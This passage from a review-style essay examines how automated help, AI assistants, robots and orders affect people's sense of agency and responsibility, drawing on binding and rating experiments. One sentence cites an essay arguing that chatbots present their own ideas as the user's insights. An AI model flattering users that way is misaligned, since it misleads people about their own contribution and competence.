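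Results from a repeat of the game show how both can be true. In *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan* (Metcalfe, Eich and Castel, 2010), 43 students rated their performance and their control from 0 to 100 after each 15-second trial.

| | Performance rating, normal | Performance rating, magic | Control rating, normal | Control rating, magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73.1 | 85.6 | 79.5 | 84.4 |
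| Children aged 8 to 10 | 69.9 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 78.4 |

The students' ratings of control rose by about 5 points with magic, but their ratings of performance rose by almost 13. They seem to have taken credit for part of the improvement and attributed the rest to something else. The children's two ratings rose by nearly the same amount, 8 and 7 points, and Metcalfe and colleagues conclude that they took full credit. Whether magic strengthened the students' sense of agency depends on the comparison, because their control ratings were higher than in normal trials but lower than expected from their performance.

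Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, who used the dot game but told participants before each trial whether the computer would help. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reports that ratings of control were still higher with help. So people can take credit for what assistance achieves even when they know they are getting it. However, knowing that help is on is different from noticing each command that fails.

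Success can change ratings of control even after the steering is over. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, gave 22 people a version of the dot game in which the computer never helped. The target switched unpredictably between white and blue. The word "Success" appeared if the dot arrived while the target was white, and "Fail" if it was blue. Participants had about 50 successes and 48 failures each. They took as long and pressed as many keys in both kinds of trial, but they reported more control over the dot after a success.

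The feedback changed the judgement of agency that people made a second or so after steering. It can't have changed how the steering felt at the time, so the result gives no reason to think that success strengthens the immediate feeling. The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. To stay close to the earlier experiment, Oishi and colleagues warned participants that the computer might ignore some key presses, although it never did. The warning gave participants a ready excuse for failing.

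Even so, success doesn't always matter most. Metcalfe, Eich and Miele (2013), in *Metacognition of agency*, varied how well the mouse worked and whether a touched X exploded every time or 75% of the time. Interference with the mouse lowered judgements of agency more than the missing explosions did.

### Overrating oneself with a language model

People who use language models often overestimate how well they did, which looks like the same effect. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with the help of AI. Participants estimated that they had got about 17 right, but the true average was about 13, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. The version of the paper published in October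 2025 covers two experiments with about 500 participants, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki research institute HIIT.

But an estimate of 17 refers to what the person and ChatGPT achieved together, so someone could give it while believing that ChatGPT did all the work. These experiments measure how well people assess a result, but don't directly measure whether they felt in control of it.

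Research on how people judge their own ability comes a little closer to measuring the sense of agency. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments, with 2,440 participants, on whether people can separate their own ability from outside help. Participants judged their ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. This fits the idea that people most easily mistake help for their own work when it comes immediately and without their asking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly describes students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model and didn't recognise that they later did worse in an exam without it. Still, believing that one has learned a skill is different from feeling that one controlled a particular result.

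In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built a program that uses language models to trace each requirement in a conversation to whoever introduced or prompted it. In 638 real conversations with chatbots, the users did most of the goal-setting, but the models did 96% to 99% of the work of carrying out the goals. When ten people saw such an analysis of their own conversations, they lowered their ratings of how much they had contributed to carrying out the task by 1.8 points on a 5-point scale. They had apparently credited themselves with much of the model's work, though some may have deferred to the analysis. As with the programming students who used ChatGPT, these ratings don't measure how much control people felt.

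People can also misremember what they contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants tried to remember whether they or an AI had come up with an idea, and which of them had elaborated it. If the AI had done only one of the two steps, the odds of remembering correctly who did the elaboration fell by more than 60%. Participants also overestimated how accurate their memories were. But memory errors can also lead people to credit the AI with their own work, so poor memory alone doesn't show that people take credit for the AI's work.

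Chatbots may also encourage the mistake. The essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) argues that chat models present their own ideas as the user's insights. Such praise could affect people much as the word "Success" did in the dot game, but the essay argues for this without testing it.

*From Use to Oversight* provides the closest evidence on felt control. Its participants wrote cover letters with an AI assistant and reported a strong sense of control, largely because they could write and edit the text themselves. Those who had received an explanation of how the assistant was built also felt in control, even though they were more likely than the others to accept mistakes that the researchers had planted. Because every participant had the assistant, the study can't show that it made them feel more in control than they would have felt writing alone.

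However, students who relied heavily on a language model to write essays felt less ownership of them than students who wrote without one, according to a study by Kosmyna and colleagues summarised in IE University's *The student brain in the age of generative AI*. The case that successful help from a language model strengthens the sense of agency is therefore mostly extrapolated from experiments with dots and cursors. A direct test would vary the quality of the model's help, keep its share of the work constant, and ask people how much control they felt.

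### Why help raises agency in some tasks and lowers it in others

The experiments that found a gain differ in several ways from those that found a loss:

| Task | Type of action | Awareness of the help | Measure | Sense of agency with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Single button press | Yes | Interval estimates, ratings | Lower |
| Mouse pulled towards a target | Continuous | At least some | Interval estimates | Lower with medium or strong help |
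| Robot arm | Continuous | Yes | Ratings | Lower |
| Dot game, 2015 | Continuous | One of 17 noticed | Ratings | Higher at long delays |
| Dot game with notice of help | Continuous | Yes | Ratings | Higher |

Continuous action probably makes it easier to lose track of individual commands, but it can't be the whole explanation. People steering the robot arm also acted continuously, and they felt less control with help even though the arm took shorter paths. Awareness of the help isn't the whole explanation either, since participants in the dot game gave higher ratings even when they knew about it.

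The losses appear in both ratings and binding, so the choice of measure matters less than it might seem. It is unknown whether binding would rise in the dot game. Oishi and colleagues point out that asking people to reproduce an interval after each trial would draw their attention from the steering to the timing.

In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017), Wen, Yamashita and Asama repeated the game with the hidden help, but asked participants after each trial whether the dot had responded late. The delays ranged from 0 to 480 ms. This time, more than half of the participants noticed that some commands failed when the dot was heading for the target. The help lowered participants' ratings at four of the five delays below 400 ms and made no difference at 400 or 480 ms.

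Wen and colleagues suggest that watching for delays made people pay more attention to their key presses and less to their success. This is plausible, but they had also changed the question. In 2015 the students rated how far the dot was under their control, whereas in 2017 they rated how far their key presses had caused it to turn. The researchers also told them in 2017 to give a lower rating whenever they realised that some presses hadn't worked, so part of the drop may show only that the students followed this instruction.

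An indirect measure changed in the opposite direction, with participants noticing the 480 ms delay less often when they had help. The researchers interpret this as a closer link between action and effect, similar to binding. But people might also infer a delay from a trial that goes badly, so smoother trials could have made them report fewer delays without changing their perception of time.

When people judge their control by combining cues, the same help can produce both a gain and a loss. Suppose they use two cues, each scored from 0 to 10 (the numbers here are invented). Help lowers the match between commands and effects from 8 to 5, because some commands fail, and raises success from 4 to 8.

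| Weight on match | Weight on success | Agency without help | Agency with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

In the top row, for example, agency without help is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. These weights suit someone who can see what each key press does, and help lowers their sense of agency by 1.6 points. The weights in the bottom row suit someone who faces a long delay and has to rely on the result, and help raises their sense of agency by 2.6 points. More generally, help changes the sense of agency by

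$$\Delta \hat{S} = w_{\text{success}} \times \text{gain in success} - w_{\text{match}} \times \text{loss of match}.$$

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 3, the change is positive whenever the weight on success is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The formula also explains why experiments with a key and a tone would find only losses. Participants in those experiments had nothing to succeed at, so the gain was zero, and any cue that automation removed could only lower the result. In the dot game, a long delay made steering so difficult that help could greatly improve performance.

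The kind of help may also matter. Pagliari and colleagues describe a semi-automatic system that blended the user's path with an ideal one and kept the sense of agency about as high as under manual control. When the system helped with the goal instead of the path, the sense of agency fell sharply, so success evidently doesn't make up for every kind of lost control.

The dot experiments didn't measure how much weight each cue actually gets. Lengthening the delay made the match less reliable, but it also made the game harder, which left more room for help to improve performance. A better test would change the delay while keeping the benefit of success constant. The experiment with the white and blue target came close, and cue integration predicts that the words "Success" and "Fail" should have mattered more at its 750 ms delay than at 250 ms. Oishi and colleagues report a wider gap between successes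 and failures with more obstacles, but they report no such effect of delay.

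## The case that people share responsibility with an AI as they do with a human partner

An assistant might change how people feel about a result because it could have acted, even if it did nothing. Suppose the radiologist's hospital sets its program to wait until she has nearly finished a scan and then mark whatever she has missed. On one scan she finds the tumour first, so the program marks nothing. She did all the work and got it right, so if she still feels less in control of the result than she would have alone, neither handing over steps nor the outcome can explain it. She may be reacting to the program as she would to a colleague looking over the same scan.

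People feel less responsible when others could also have acted, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The classic example is the bystander effect, studied by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are around. *Social Agency as a continuum* links the same idea to people taking more risks, behaving more aggressively and putting less effort into group tasks. Researchers have since looked for this reduced effort in human-robot teams. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people feel at the time, and a bystander who failed to help has an obvious motive to decide afterwards that it was someone else's job.

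### A partner who could have stopped the ball

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, tested whether diffusion of responsibility is only an excuse of this kind. Participants came in pairs and sat in separate rooms. Each believed they were playing a computer game with the other, but a program made the partner's moves. A ball rolled down a slope, and a player could press a button to stop it before it crashed. Participants always knew who had stopped it, yet they reported less control over the outcome when the partner could also have acted.

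The feedback-related negativity, an electrical brain response to the result, was also smaller in the shared game. Beyer and colleagues take this as a sign that people monitor outcomes less closely when someone else could have acted. People don't produce this response to excuse themselves, so it suggests that the partner affected more than what participants chose to report.

Responsibility ratings from human groups support the same conclusion. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, people who decided alone, in pairs or in groups considered themselves more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. The gap was about as large when people decided alone as when they decided with others. It should have been larger with others if people mainly used them as an excuse for failure.

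A follow-up by Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, used an inflating balloon and added brain scans. Participants lost between 1 and 30 points if they stopped the balloon, and generally lost less the longer they waited. If it burst, both players lost 80 to 99 points. If the partner stopped it, the participant lost nothing. These payoffs mimic the position of a bystander, who pays something for helping but would pay more if nobody helped. Let $p$ be the chance that the partner will act, $c$ the cost of acting and $b$ the cost of a burst. A participant deciding at the last moment does better to leave it to the partner if

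$$(1-p)\,b < c.$$

For example, if she loses 15 points by acting and 90 points from a burst, she should leave it only if she is more than 83% sure her partner will act.

In trials where the participant stopped the balloon, the 20 people in the scanner rated their control about half a point lower on a scale from 1 to 8 when the partner could have acted. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the decision. A participant with a partner has to guess what the partner will do, which makes it harder to choose when to press, and earlier experiments had shown that a harder choice weakens the sense of agency.

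The scans only partly support this explanation. The precuneus, an area involved in thinking about other minds, was more active when the partner could act, and the more active it was on a trial, the less control participants reported. The temporo-parietal junction, another area with this role, was also more active with a partner, but its activity was unrelated to the ratings. If guessing at the partner's intentions weakens the sense of control, activity in both areas might be expected to correlate with the ratings.

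### A toy robot and a faulty pump

*Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the human partner with Cozmo, a toy robot with wheels and a lifting arm. Thirty participants each sat facing Cozmo across a screen that lay flat on the table. They could stop the balloon inflating by tapping a cube, and Cozmo had its own cube. In half the blocks, Cozmo moved away from its cube and went into sleep mode. In the other half, it stayed by the cube, and a program made it tap late in the inflation if the participant hadn't acted by then, on at most 60% of trials. A coloured dot showed who had stopped the balloon.

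When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.50 out of 8 on average with Cozmo asleep and 6.23 with it awake. They lost slightly fewer points with Cozmo awake, so worse results can't explain the lower ratings.

But a simpler explanation than diffusion of responsibility is that each tap actually made less difference with Cozmo awake, because the balloon might have stopped anyway. To test this, Ciardo and colleagues gave 30 new participants two air pumps in place of the robot. One looked brand new and would inflate the balloon until it burst. The other was supposedly faulty and sometimes broke down before the balloon reached the pin, which spared the participant any loss. Participants therefore faced the same gamble as with Cozmo, but without anyone or anything choosing to act. They rated their control at 5.82 with the new pump and 5.72 with the faulty one,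 a difference that was not significant.

Ciardo and colleagues conclude that a machine weakens people's sense of control only if they see it as an intentional agent. The pump is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They never tested directly whether the robot lowered people's sense of control more than the pump did. They estimated the pump's effect at 0.09 points with a t value below 1, so the standard error was at least about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval must reach roughly 0.27 or beyond. The robot's effect in the same kind of model was 0.29. A faulty pump could therefore lower people's sense of control almost as much as a robot without this experiment detecting it.

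People also stopped the balloon earlier when the faulty pump was inflating it, and their ratings were lower throughout than in the robot experiment. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that describing the pump as faulty may have made the whole set-up seem unreliable.

In a third experiment, 26 people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human on another. A screen hid the human's face, and the human acted when prompted through headphones, so that both partners followed the same strategy. Averaged over the two partners, felt control fell from 6.58 when people played alone to 6.28 when they shared the game, with no significant difference between human and robot. The true difference could still be almost 0.2 points, but because the same people played with both partners, this is better evidence than the pump experiment that a robot can have the same effect as a human.

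### A smiling face on a screen

Cozmo has a body and can tap a cube. Ciardo and colleagues suspected that its body mattered, because people have trouble seeing a program without a body as the cause of anything. Most AI assistants have no body. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested a partner with no physical presence and measured binding as well as control.

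The partner was "Bobby", a smiling emoji whose moves followed a script. On each trial a circle grew on the screen, and the participant pressed the spacebar to stop it before it turned red. Participants lost fewer points the later the circle was stopped, but lost the most if it turned red. Each press produced a tone, and the circle turned green 600, 800 or 1,000 ms later. Participants then saw how many points they had lost and who had acted. They held down the spacebar for as long as they thought had passed between the tone and the colour change, and finally rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

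Each participant completed 24 trials alone, 24 with Bobby and 24 in which they only watched the circle stop by itself. In 30% of the trials with Bobby, the program could stop the circle, but only after it had passed 80% of its maximum size. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the participant had acted.

The second experiment used delays of 750, 1,000 and 1,250 ms and added a condition in which Bobby observed but couldn't intervene. The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second. In the table, a lower ratio of reproduced to actual time means stronger binding:

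| | Alone | Bobby observing | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, control rating | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Experiment 1, time ratio | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2, control rating | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Experiment 2, time ratio | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

In both experiments, participants felt less control when Bobby could act than when they played alone, so a partner can have this effect without a body. Being observed by Bobby made no reliable difference to the ratings, so Bobby's presence alone was not enough. However, binding was stronger with Bobby than alone, as if participants felt more agency.

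Le and colleagues explain the split by two parallel processes. Participants with a partner consciously try to work out whether it will act, which makes the decision harder and lowers their rating of control, as in Beyer's model. Meanwhile, they can leave the circle to Bobby, an option they don't have alone. This makes pressing the key a choice, and earlier research had found that having more options strengthens binding. Le and colleagues add that the motor system may bind an action more tightly to its effect when it has to distinguish a person's own actions from a partner's.

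The evidence for the drop in control is much stronger than for the rise in binding. With both experiments combined, the data were over a thousand times more likely if Bobby lowered control ratings than if it didn't, but only about three times more likely if it strengthened binding than if it didn't. Le and colleagues also conclude that binding increased only because Bobby could act. The second experiment doesn't establish this, since binding was not reliably stronger when Bobby could act than when it observed.

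The trials also differed. Participants stopped the circle in about 82% of trials alone but in only 66% to 68% with Bobby. In some of the other trials with Bobby, they hesitated and Bobby stepped in first, so the trials in which they did act may have been those in which they were most alert or determined. Le and colleagues found that people who acted more often didn't give different answers, but this compares people, not the trials within each person.

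Their explanation would be easy to test with something like the faulty pump. If a circle sometimes stopped by itself, a lone player would also have the option of leaving it. Binding should then rise without a partner, while ratings of control should fall much less, because there would be nobody's mind to guess at. If ratings fell just as much, the partner's supposed intentions would not explain the drop. (A split between binding and ratings also bears on whether binding measures agency at all.)

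In the games with the ball, the balloon and the circle, participants rated their control. Le and colleagues interpret the ratings as reflecting how people attribute responsibility, but a participant could easily feel little control over how many points she lost and still consider the loss her own doing. The claim that people share responsibility with machines is therefore an inference from shared control.

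### Agency over what the partner does

These games measure how a partner affects people's control over their own actions. People might also treat a machine as a partner by feeling some agency over what it does. Loehr (2022), in *The Sense of Agency in Joint Action*, distinguishes the sense that "I did that" or "you did that" from joint agency, the sense that "we did that together", as two friends might feel after moving a couch. Vicarious agency differs from both because a person can feel it while only watching someone else act.

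People often show no vicarious agency, the sense of agency over a partner's actions, when the partner is a computer. Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall (2011) compared human and computer co-actors in a task in which either partner's key press could produce a tone. *Social Agency as a continuum* describes a condition in which the first person to act in a human pair changed from trial to trial, so the partners couldn't easily tell who had caused the tone 200 ms later. It classifies the result as "we" agency, in which the boundary between self and partner blurs. Vicarious agency was missing when the co-actor was a computer. Sahaï and colleagues (2019) later compared working alone, with another person and with a desktop computer. Ciardo and colleagues report that this experiment also found no vicarious agency over the computer's actions.

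The usual explanation is that people understand another person's movement by simulating it with their own motor system, which they can't do for a computer. This predicts that people should respond to a machine with a human-like body more as they do to a person, and a second study by Sahaï and colleagues (2023) supported this. People worked beside another human, a humanoid robot or a simple motor-driven device on a joint Simon task, in which each partner responds to only one of two signals. According to *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, 2025), these participants estimated the intervals after their own and their partner's actions similarly when the partner was the human or the humanoid robot.

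These findings are compatible with the experiments with Cozmo and Bobby. A person can feel no agency over what a computer does and still feel less control over their own actions because it might step in. For example, a radiologist might never say "we found it" about herself and the program, but still feel less in control of her own finding. However, the findings count against the broader claim that people treat machines just as they treat human partners.

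*Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) found less of a contrast between humans and computers. Participants pressed a button through a device that let them feel the force of their partner's movements, and binding was no stronger overall with a human than with a computer. In human pairs, though, people who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed stronger binding, and this went along with one partner leading and the other following. This relationship did not appear with the simple computer partner. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movement is, rather than whether the partner has intentions. The lack of an overall difference between human and computer partners gives this some support. The relationship with leading and following is weaker support, since people may have taken the lead because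 they felt more in control.

### Introducing the robot

The same machine can count as a partner for one person and not for another. In the first of two experiments by Pascolini and colleagues, about 30 students pressed a key themselves, watched the experimenter press it, or watched a Cozmo robot press it. A tone followed 500 to 1,500 ms later. In a control condition, two computer tones marked the interval. On average, the students showed some binding for Cozmo's presses, meaning that they underestimated the time between press and tone, but they fell into two clusters. One group underestimated the interval as much for Cozmo as for a human, and the other judged it about as accurately as the interval between the two computer tones.

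Pascolini and colleagues suspected that the first group saw Cozmo as a character and the second saw it as a device, so they tried to produce both attitudes. Before the timing task, 112 new students played a five-minute game in which they slid a cube towards Cozmo and tried to pull it away before Cozmo could tap it. For half of them, Cozmo seemed to act by itself and showed joy or disappointment at the result. The others could see the experimenter controlling it.

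Students who had met Cozmo as a character later showed binding for its key presses, though less than for a human's. Those who had met it as a device showed none, and the statistics supported a true absence of binding rather than a failure to detect it. The whole difference between the groups was accounted for by their questionnaire answers about whether mental states best explained Cozmo's behaviour. But the students answered the questionnaire after the task, so the result can't show that their beliefs caused the binding.

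The timing task also differed between the groups, because the experimenter operated Cozmo in full view of the device group but from outside the room for the character group. A visible operator might have distracted the device group from the interval. But this group could see that a human was deciding when Cozmo pressed the key, and they still showed no binding. Evidently, a human intention behind an action is not enough to produce binding if the thing performing the action looks like a tool.

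Two studies with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, also suggest that people's beliefs about the robot matter. *Human‑likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) links people's vicarious sense of agency over the robot's actions to how human-like and intentional it seems. In *When performing actions with robots* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024), people developed joint agency with the robot when the researchers had presented it as an intentional agent.

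However, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, found binding when a button went down by itself, with no visible finger or robot arm pressing it, as well as when a separate group pressed the button themselves. Participants timed the tones that followed. The researchers also varied whether participants could expect a particular tone, to check whether binding depends on having learned which tone a press produces.

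Brain recordings suggested that agency over one's own actions depends partly on motor predictions, which affect an early brain response to the tone. Vicarious agency seemed to depend instead on a slightly later response that Roselli and colleagues associate with more cognitive prediction, such as expecting a tone to follow a button press.

This is hard to reconcile with the students who watched Cozmo press a key and showed no binding, because people have even less reason to see a self-moving button as a partner. Different methods may explain the conflict. Pascolini and colleagues compared Cozmo's presses with pairs of computer tones, so in their baseline, too, people could use the first event to predict the second. Roselli and colleagues used the clock procedure, where usually nothing precedes the baseline tone. Any event that reliably predicts the tone might then produce binding, whether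 or not people feel agency over it.

### What makes a machine a partner

The ability to act has the clearest support among the features that might make a machine a partner, at least when the question is whether people feel less control over their own actions. Bobby lowered people's ratings when it could stop the circle, but not when it could only observe. A related experiment, *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality*, put a partner beside the participant with her hand resting under a button that a computer moved. How much participants took the partner's key into account depended on whether she seemed to perform the action, not on whether she seemed to intend it. But the experiment didn't measure the sense of agency.

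Apparent intention may still matter for the loss of control, but nobody has isolated its effect. Cozmo differed from the faulty pump both in acting and in seeming to act intentionally. A study could separate the two by having people play the balloon game with Cozmo after meeting it either as a character or as a device. Differences between people don't so far suggest that intention matters. Participants who found Cozmo more lifelike or intelligent didn't report less control when playing with it, and neither did Bobby's partners who were more inclined to see human traits in machines. These are weak tests because they used how much control people reported with the partner, not how much less they reported than when acting alone.

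The two introductions to Cozmo and the iCub studies give intention better support as an explanation for agency over the machine's own actions. But results with the button that moves by itself suggest that predictability can be enough, if binding is a fair measure of vicarious agency.

Under Beyer's model, people feel less in control when a machine might step in because they have to guess what it will do, so a partner that always acted at the same moment should barely affect them. Cozmo and Bobby both acted on some trials and not others, and no one has compared them with a partner that never varies. If the model is right, a program that marks every shadow above a certain size would leave a radiologist's sense of control mostly intact, while one that catches some tumours and misses others would weaken it, even on scans where she finds the tumour first. But given the payoffs in the balloon game,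 the reliable program would also give her more reason to wait.

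## The case that following an AI resembles obeying orders

Bobby and Cozmo could step in, but they never told anyone what to do, whereas many AI systems recommend actions. If a radiologist follows a program's recommendation to order a biopsy, she presses the key, but the program has chosen the action. Her position is a little like that of a soldier following an order. People who have done harm under orders often say they didn't feel responsible for it, and if the comparison holds, people who follow an AI may come to feel the same.

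In the best-known experiments on obedience, published by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in 1963, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a stranger what seemed to be painful electric shocks. Most of them went up to the highest setting. Milgram explained this as an "agentic shift", in which people under orders stop experiencing their actions as their own and treat them as belonging to the authority. But the shocks were fake, and some volunteers may have suspected this. Their behaviour and any later excuses also don't show what they felt at the time.

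### Real shocks and small fines

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used interval estimation with people who could really harm each other. Sixty female students in London sat face to face in pairs, with a keyboard between them. One played the agent and the other the victim, and they swapped roles halfway through. In one group, the agent could press one key to take 5 pence from the victim or another to leave the money alone. In a smaller group, the first key gave the victim a painful shock that made her hand twitch, and earned the agent 5 pence. Either key produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and the agent estimated the delay.

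Each agent completed 60 trials in each of four conditions:

- She chose freely between the two keys while the experimenter looked elsewhere.
- The experimenter stood beside her, watched her and told her on every trial whether to do harm.
- She pressed a single key whenever she liked, and no harm followed.
- The experimenter pushed her finger down on the key, and no harm followed.

When agents could choose, they did harm on slightly more than half of the trials. Their estimates averaged 370 ms under free choice and 437 ms under orders. Caspar and colleagues interpret the longer estimates under orders as weaker binding, and so as less agency. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those made when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down. They suggest that people who obey may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones.

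The difference between orders and free choice was similar for fines and shocks, and it did not depend significantly on whether the agent did any harm on a given trial. So an order to leave the victim alone seems to have had much the same effect as an order to hurt her. This counts against the simpler explanation that people misjudge time because hurting someone upsets them. If the effect carries over to AI, it should therefore not be limited to harmful recommendations.

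A second experiment in Brussels, with 20 students and only shocks, again produced shorter estimates under free choice (366 ms) than under orders (425 ms). Agents also rated how responsible they had felt in each condition, and scalp electrodes recorded the N1, an early brain response to the tone.

| | Free choice | Own key press, no harm | Orders | Finger pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | 87% | 56% | 35% | 18% |
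| Size of the N1 (microvolts) | 10.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Agents felt far less responsible when following orders than when choosing for themselves, but about twice as responsible as when someone else moved their finger. They evidently did not see themselves as mere instruments.

The brain response is harder to interpret. Caspar and colleagues see the smaller N1 under orders as a sign that people distance themselves from the outcome. But the N1 was even smaller than when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down, and the two should have been similar if obeying were like a passive movement. Agents may have paid less attention to the tone with an experimenter standing over them. The brain also often dampens sensations that people produce themselves, so a smaller response could be a sign of more agency. Caspar and colleagues point out, however, that the tones came too late for this kind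 of dampening.

An order subjects the agent to someone's authority and takes away her choice between the keys. The first experiment gives some reason to think that losing the choice matters by itself. When agents had only one key and nobody gave orders, their estimates were still longer than under free choice. This comparison is confounded, because the single key did no harm and earned no money. But earlier research had also found a stronger sense of agency when people had more actions to choose from. If orders reduce the sense of agency mainly by removing choice, AI advice should reduce it less, because the person can still choose.

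### How well the effect holds up

The 2016 experiments had three weaknesses. In London, the free-choice condition always came before the orders, which may have affected the estimates. Agents who had already been the victim might have wanted revenge, and the experimenters who gave the orders may have unintentionally influenced the results. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with fines and avoided all three problems. They tested 45 people through online meetings. The experimenter explained the game and left, and the remaining instructions were recorded. Participants were always the agent, and a stand-in played the victim. About half began with free choice and the rest with orders.

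Estimates averaged 370 ms under orders and 348 ms under free choice, regardless of which condition came first. The difference is about a third of the original one, perhaps because people at home are more distracted. Still, recorded orders lengthened the estimates without an experimenter in sight, which makes the setup more like a program giving instructions. But Akyüz and colleagues didn't check whether participants believed the victim was real. For anyone who didn't, the task was just to press one of two keys, either as they liked or as a recording told them to. So the longer estimates may come more from losing a choice than from obeying an order to do harm.

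Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, scanned the brains of civilians and of officer cadets, who obey orders for a living, while they either chose freely whether to give a mild shock or followed orders. Participants acted as the agent in some trials and in others as the commander, who tells an agent what to do. In both roles, binding indicated less agency under orders than under free choice. Brain activity did not differ between cadets and civilians after statistical correction.

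The study included only 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, notes that officers train to take responsibility for their actions, and that an earlier study found a weaker sense of agency among people of low military rank. The project's final report, *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*, adds that the two groups did differ when resisting orders.

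In contrast to the earlier experiments, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) reported that coercion did not reduce participants' sense of agency. Participants were given the same kind of choice, between shocking someone and refraining, while in a scanner.

### Whether responsibility passes to the commander

If people who obey orders lose some of their sense of agency, the person giving the orders might gain it. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give a shock and the commander only watched. In the other, the commander decided and told the agent what to do. The commander and agent both estimated the delay between the agent's key press and a tone.

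Agents' time estimates rose from 437 ms when they decided for themselves to 487 ms under orders. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477 ms) or just watched (475 ms), and the statistics supported there being no difference. Yet commanders rated themselves 82% responsible when they gave orders, not significantly less than the 89% that agents reported when they decided for themselves. Agents under orders reported 41%. So commanders accepted responsibility when asked, but their time estimates showed no sign of it.

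These commanders had only spoken, so a second experiment gave them a key to press, as the agents had. Pressing it displayed an instruction on the agent's screen, and the commander estimated the time from her own key press to the tone. Her estimates were again no shorter when the agent had to obey than when the agent could refuse.

The second experiment also included a condition in which chance decided whether the agent saw the instruction that the commander had chosen or the opposite one. The ratings of responsibility show an interesting pattern when added together:

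| | Agent | Commander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could refuse the instruction | 83% | 42% | 125 |
| Agent had to obey | 37% | 90% | 127 |
| Agent had to obey a randomised instruction | 36% | 64% | 100 |

The two ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, but almost all the responsibility that agents gave up under orders reappeared in the commanders' ratings. When a random process came between commander and agent, commanders felt less responsible and agents felt no more responsible, so the total fell by about a fifth. The same people rated both roles at the end of the session and may have tried to make their answers balance. Even so, the last row suggests how a machine in the chain of command could reduce the total responsibility people feel. A commander who can't predict what an AI system will pass on is in a similar position, even though the system isn't random.

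An earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues (2014), as Didion and colleagues describe it, also found that the sense of agency did not extend to the last effect in a sequence of actions. A leader pressed a button, which produced an effect. A follower responded by pressing another button as quickly as possible, which produced a second effect. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither partner showed it for the second effect. The leaders had only one button and nothing to decide, which may have weakened their sense of agency. The commanders in the 2018 experiments had a decision to make, but this made no difference to their binding.

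A machine can also carry out the order. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 48 people pressed a key to tell either a human or a non-humanoid robot whether to shock a victim. In a third condition, they passed on the experimenter's order to a human. Participants rated themselves 86% responsible when commanding the robot, 76% when commanding the human and 56% when passing on an order. Their estimates of the time between the key press and the tone that followed did not differ between conditions. Only 28 people gave usable estimates, but the statistical evidence clearly favoured no difference.

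This conflicts with the later scanner study, in which commanders who followed orders showed weaker binding than commanders who chose freely. The ratings are easier to interpret, since people seem to give up less responsibility to a robot than to another person. But the robot only did as it was told, and users might assign more responsibility to a coding agent that decides how to fulfil a request.

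### Giving instructions to a computer

People who ask an AI to write code or send a message are more like commanders than subordinates. Didion and colleagues adapted Pfister's experiment to this situation by making the follower a computer. In their first experiment, which ran online and included 35 people in the analysis, a key press produced a beep, a synthetic voice named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in half of the trials, and pressed the space bar to let the computer choose in the rest. They underestimated the delay before the beep, judged the delay before the voice about correctly on average, and overestimated the delay before the movement.

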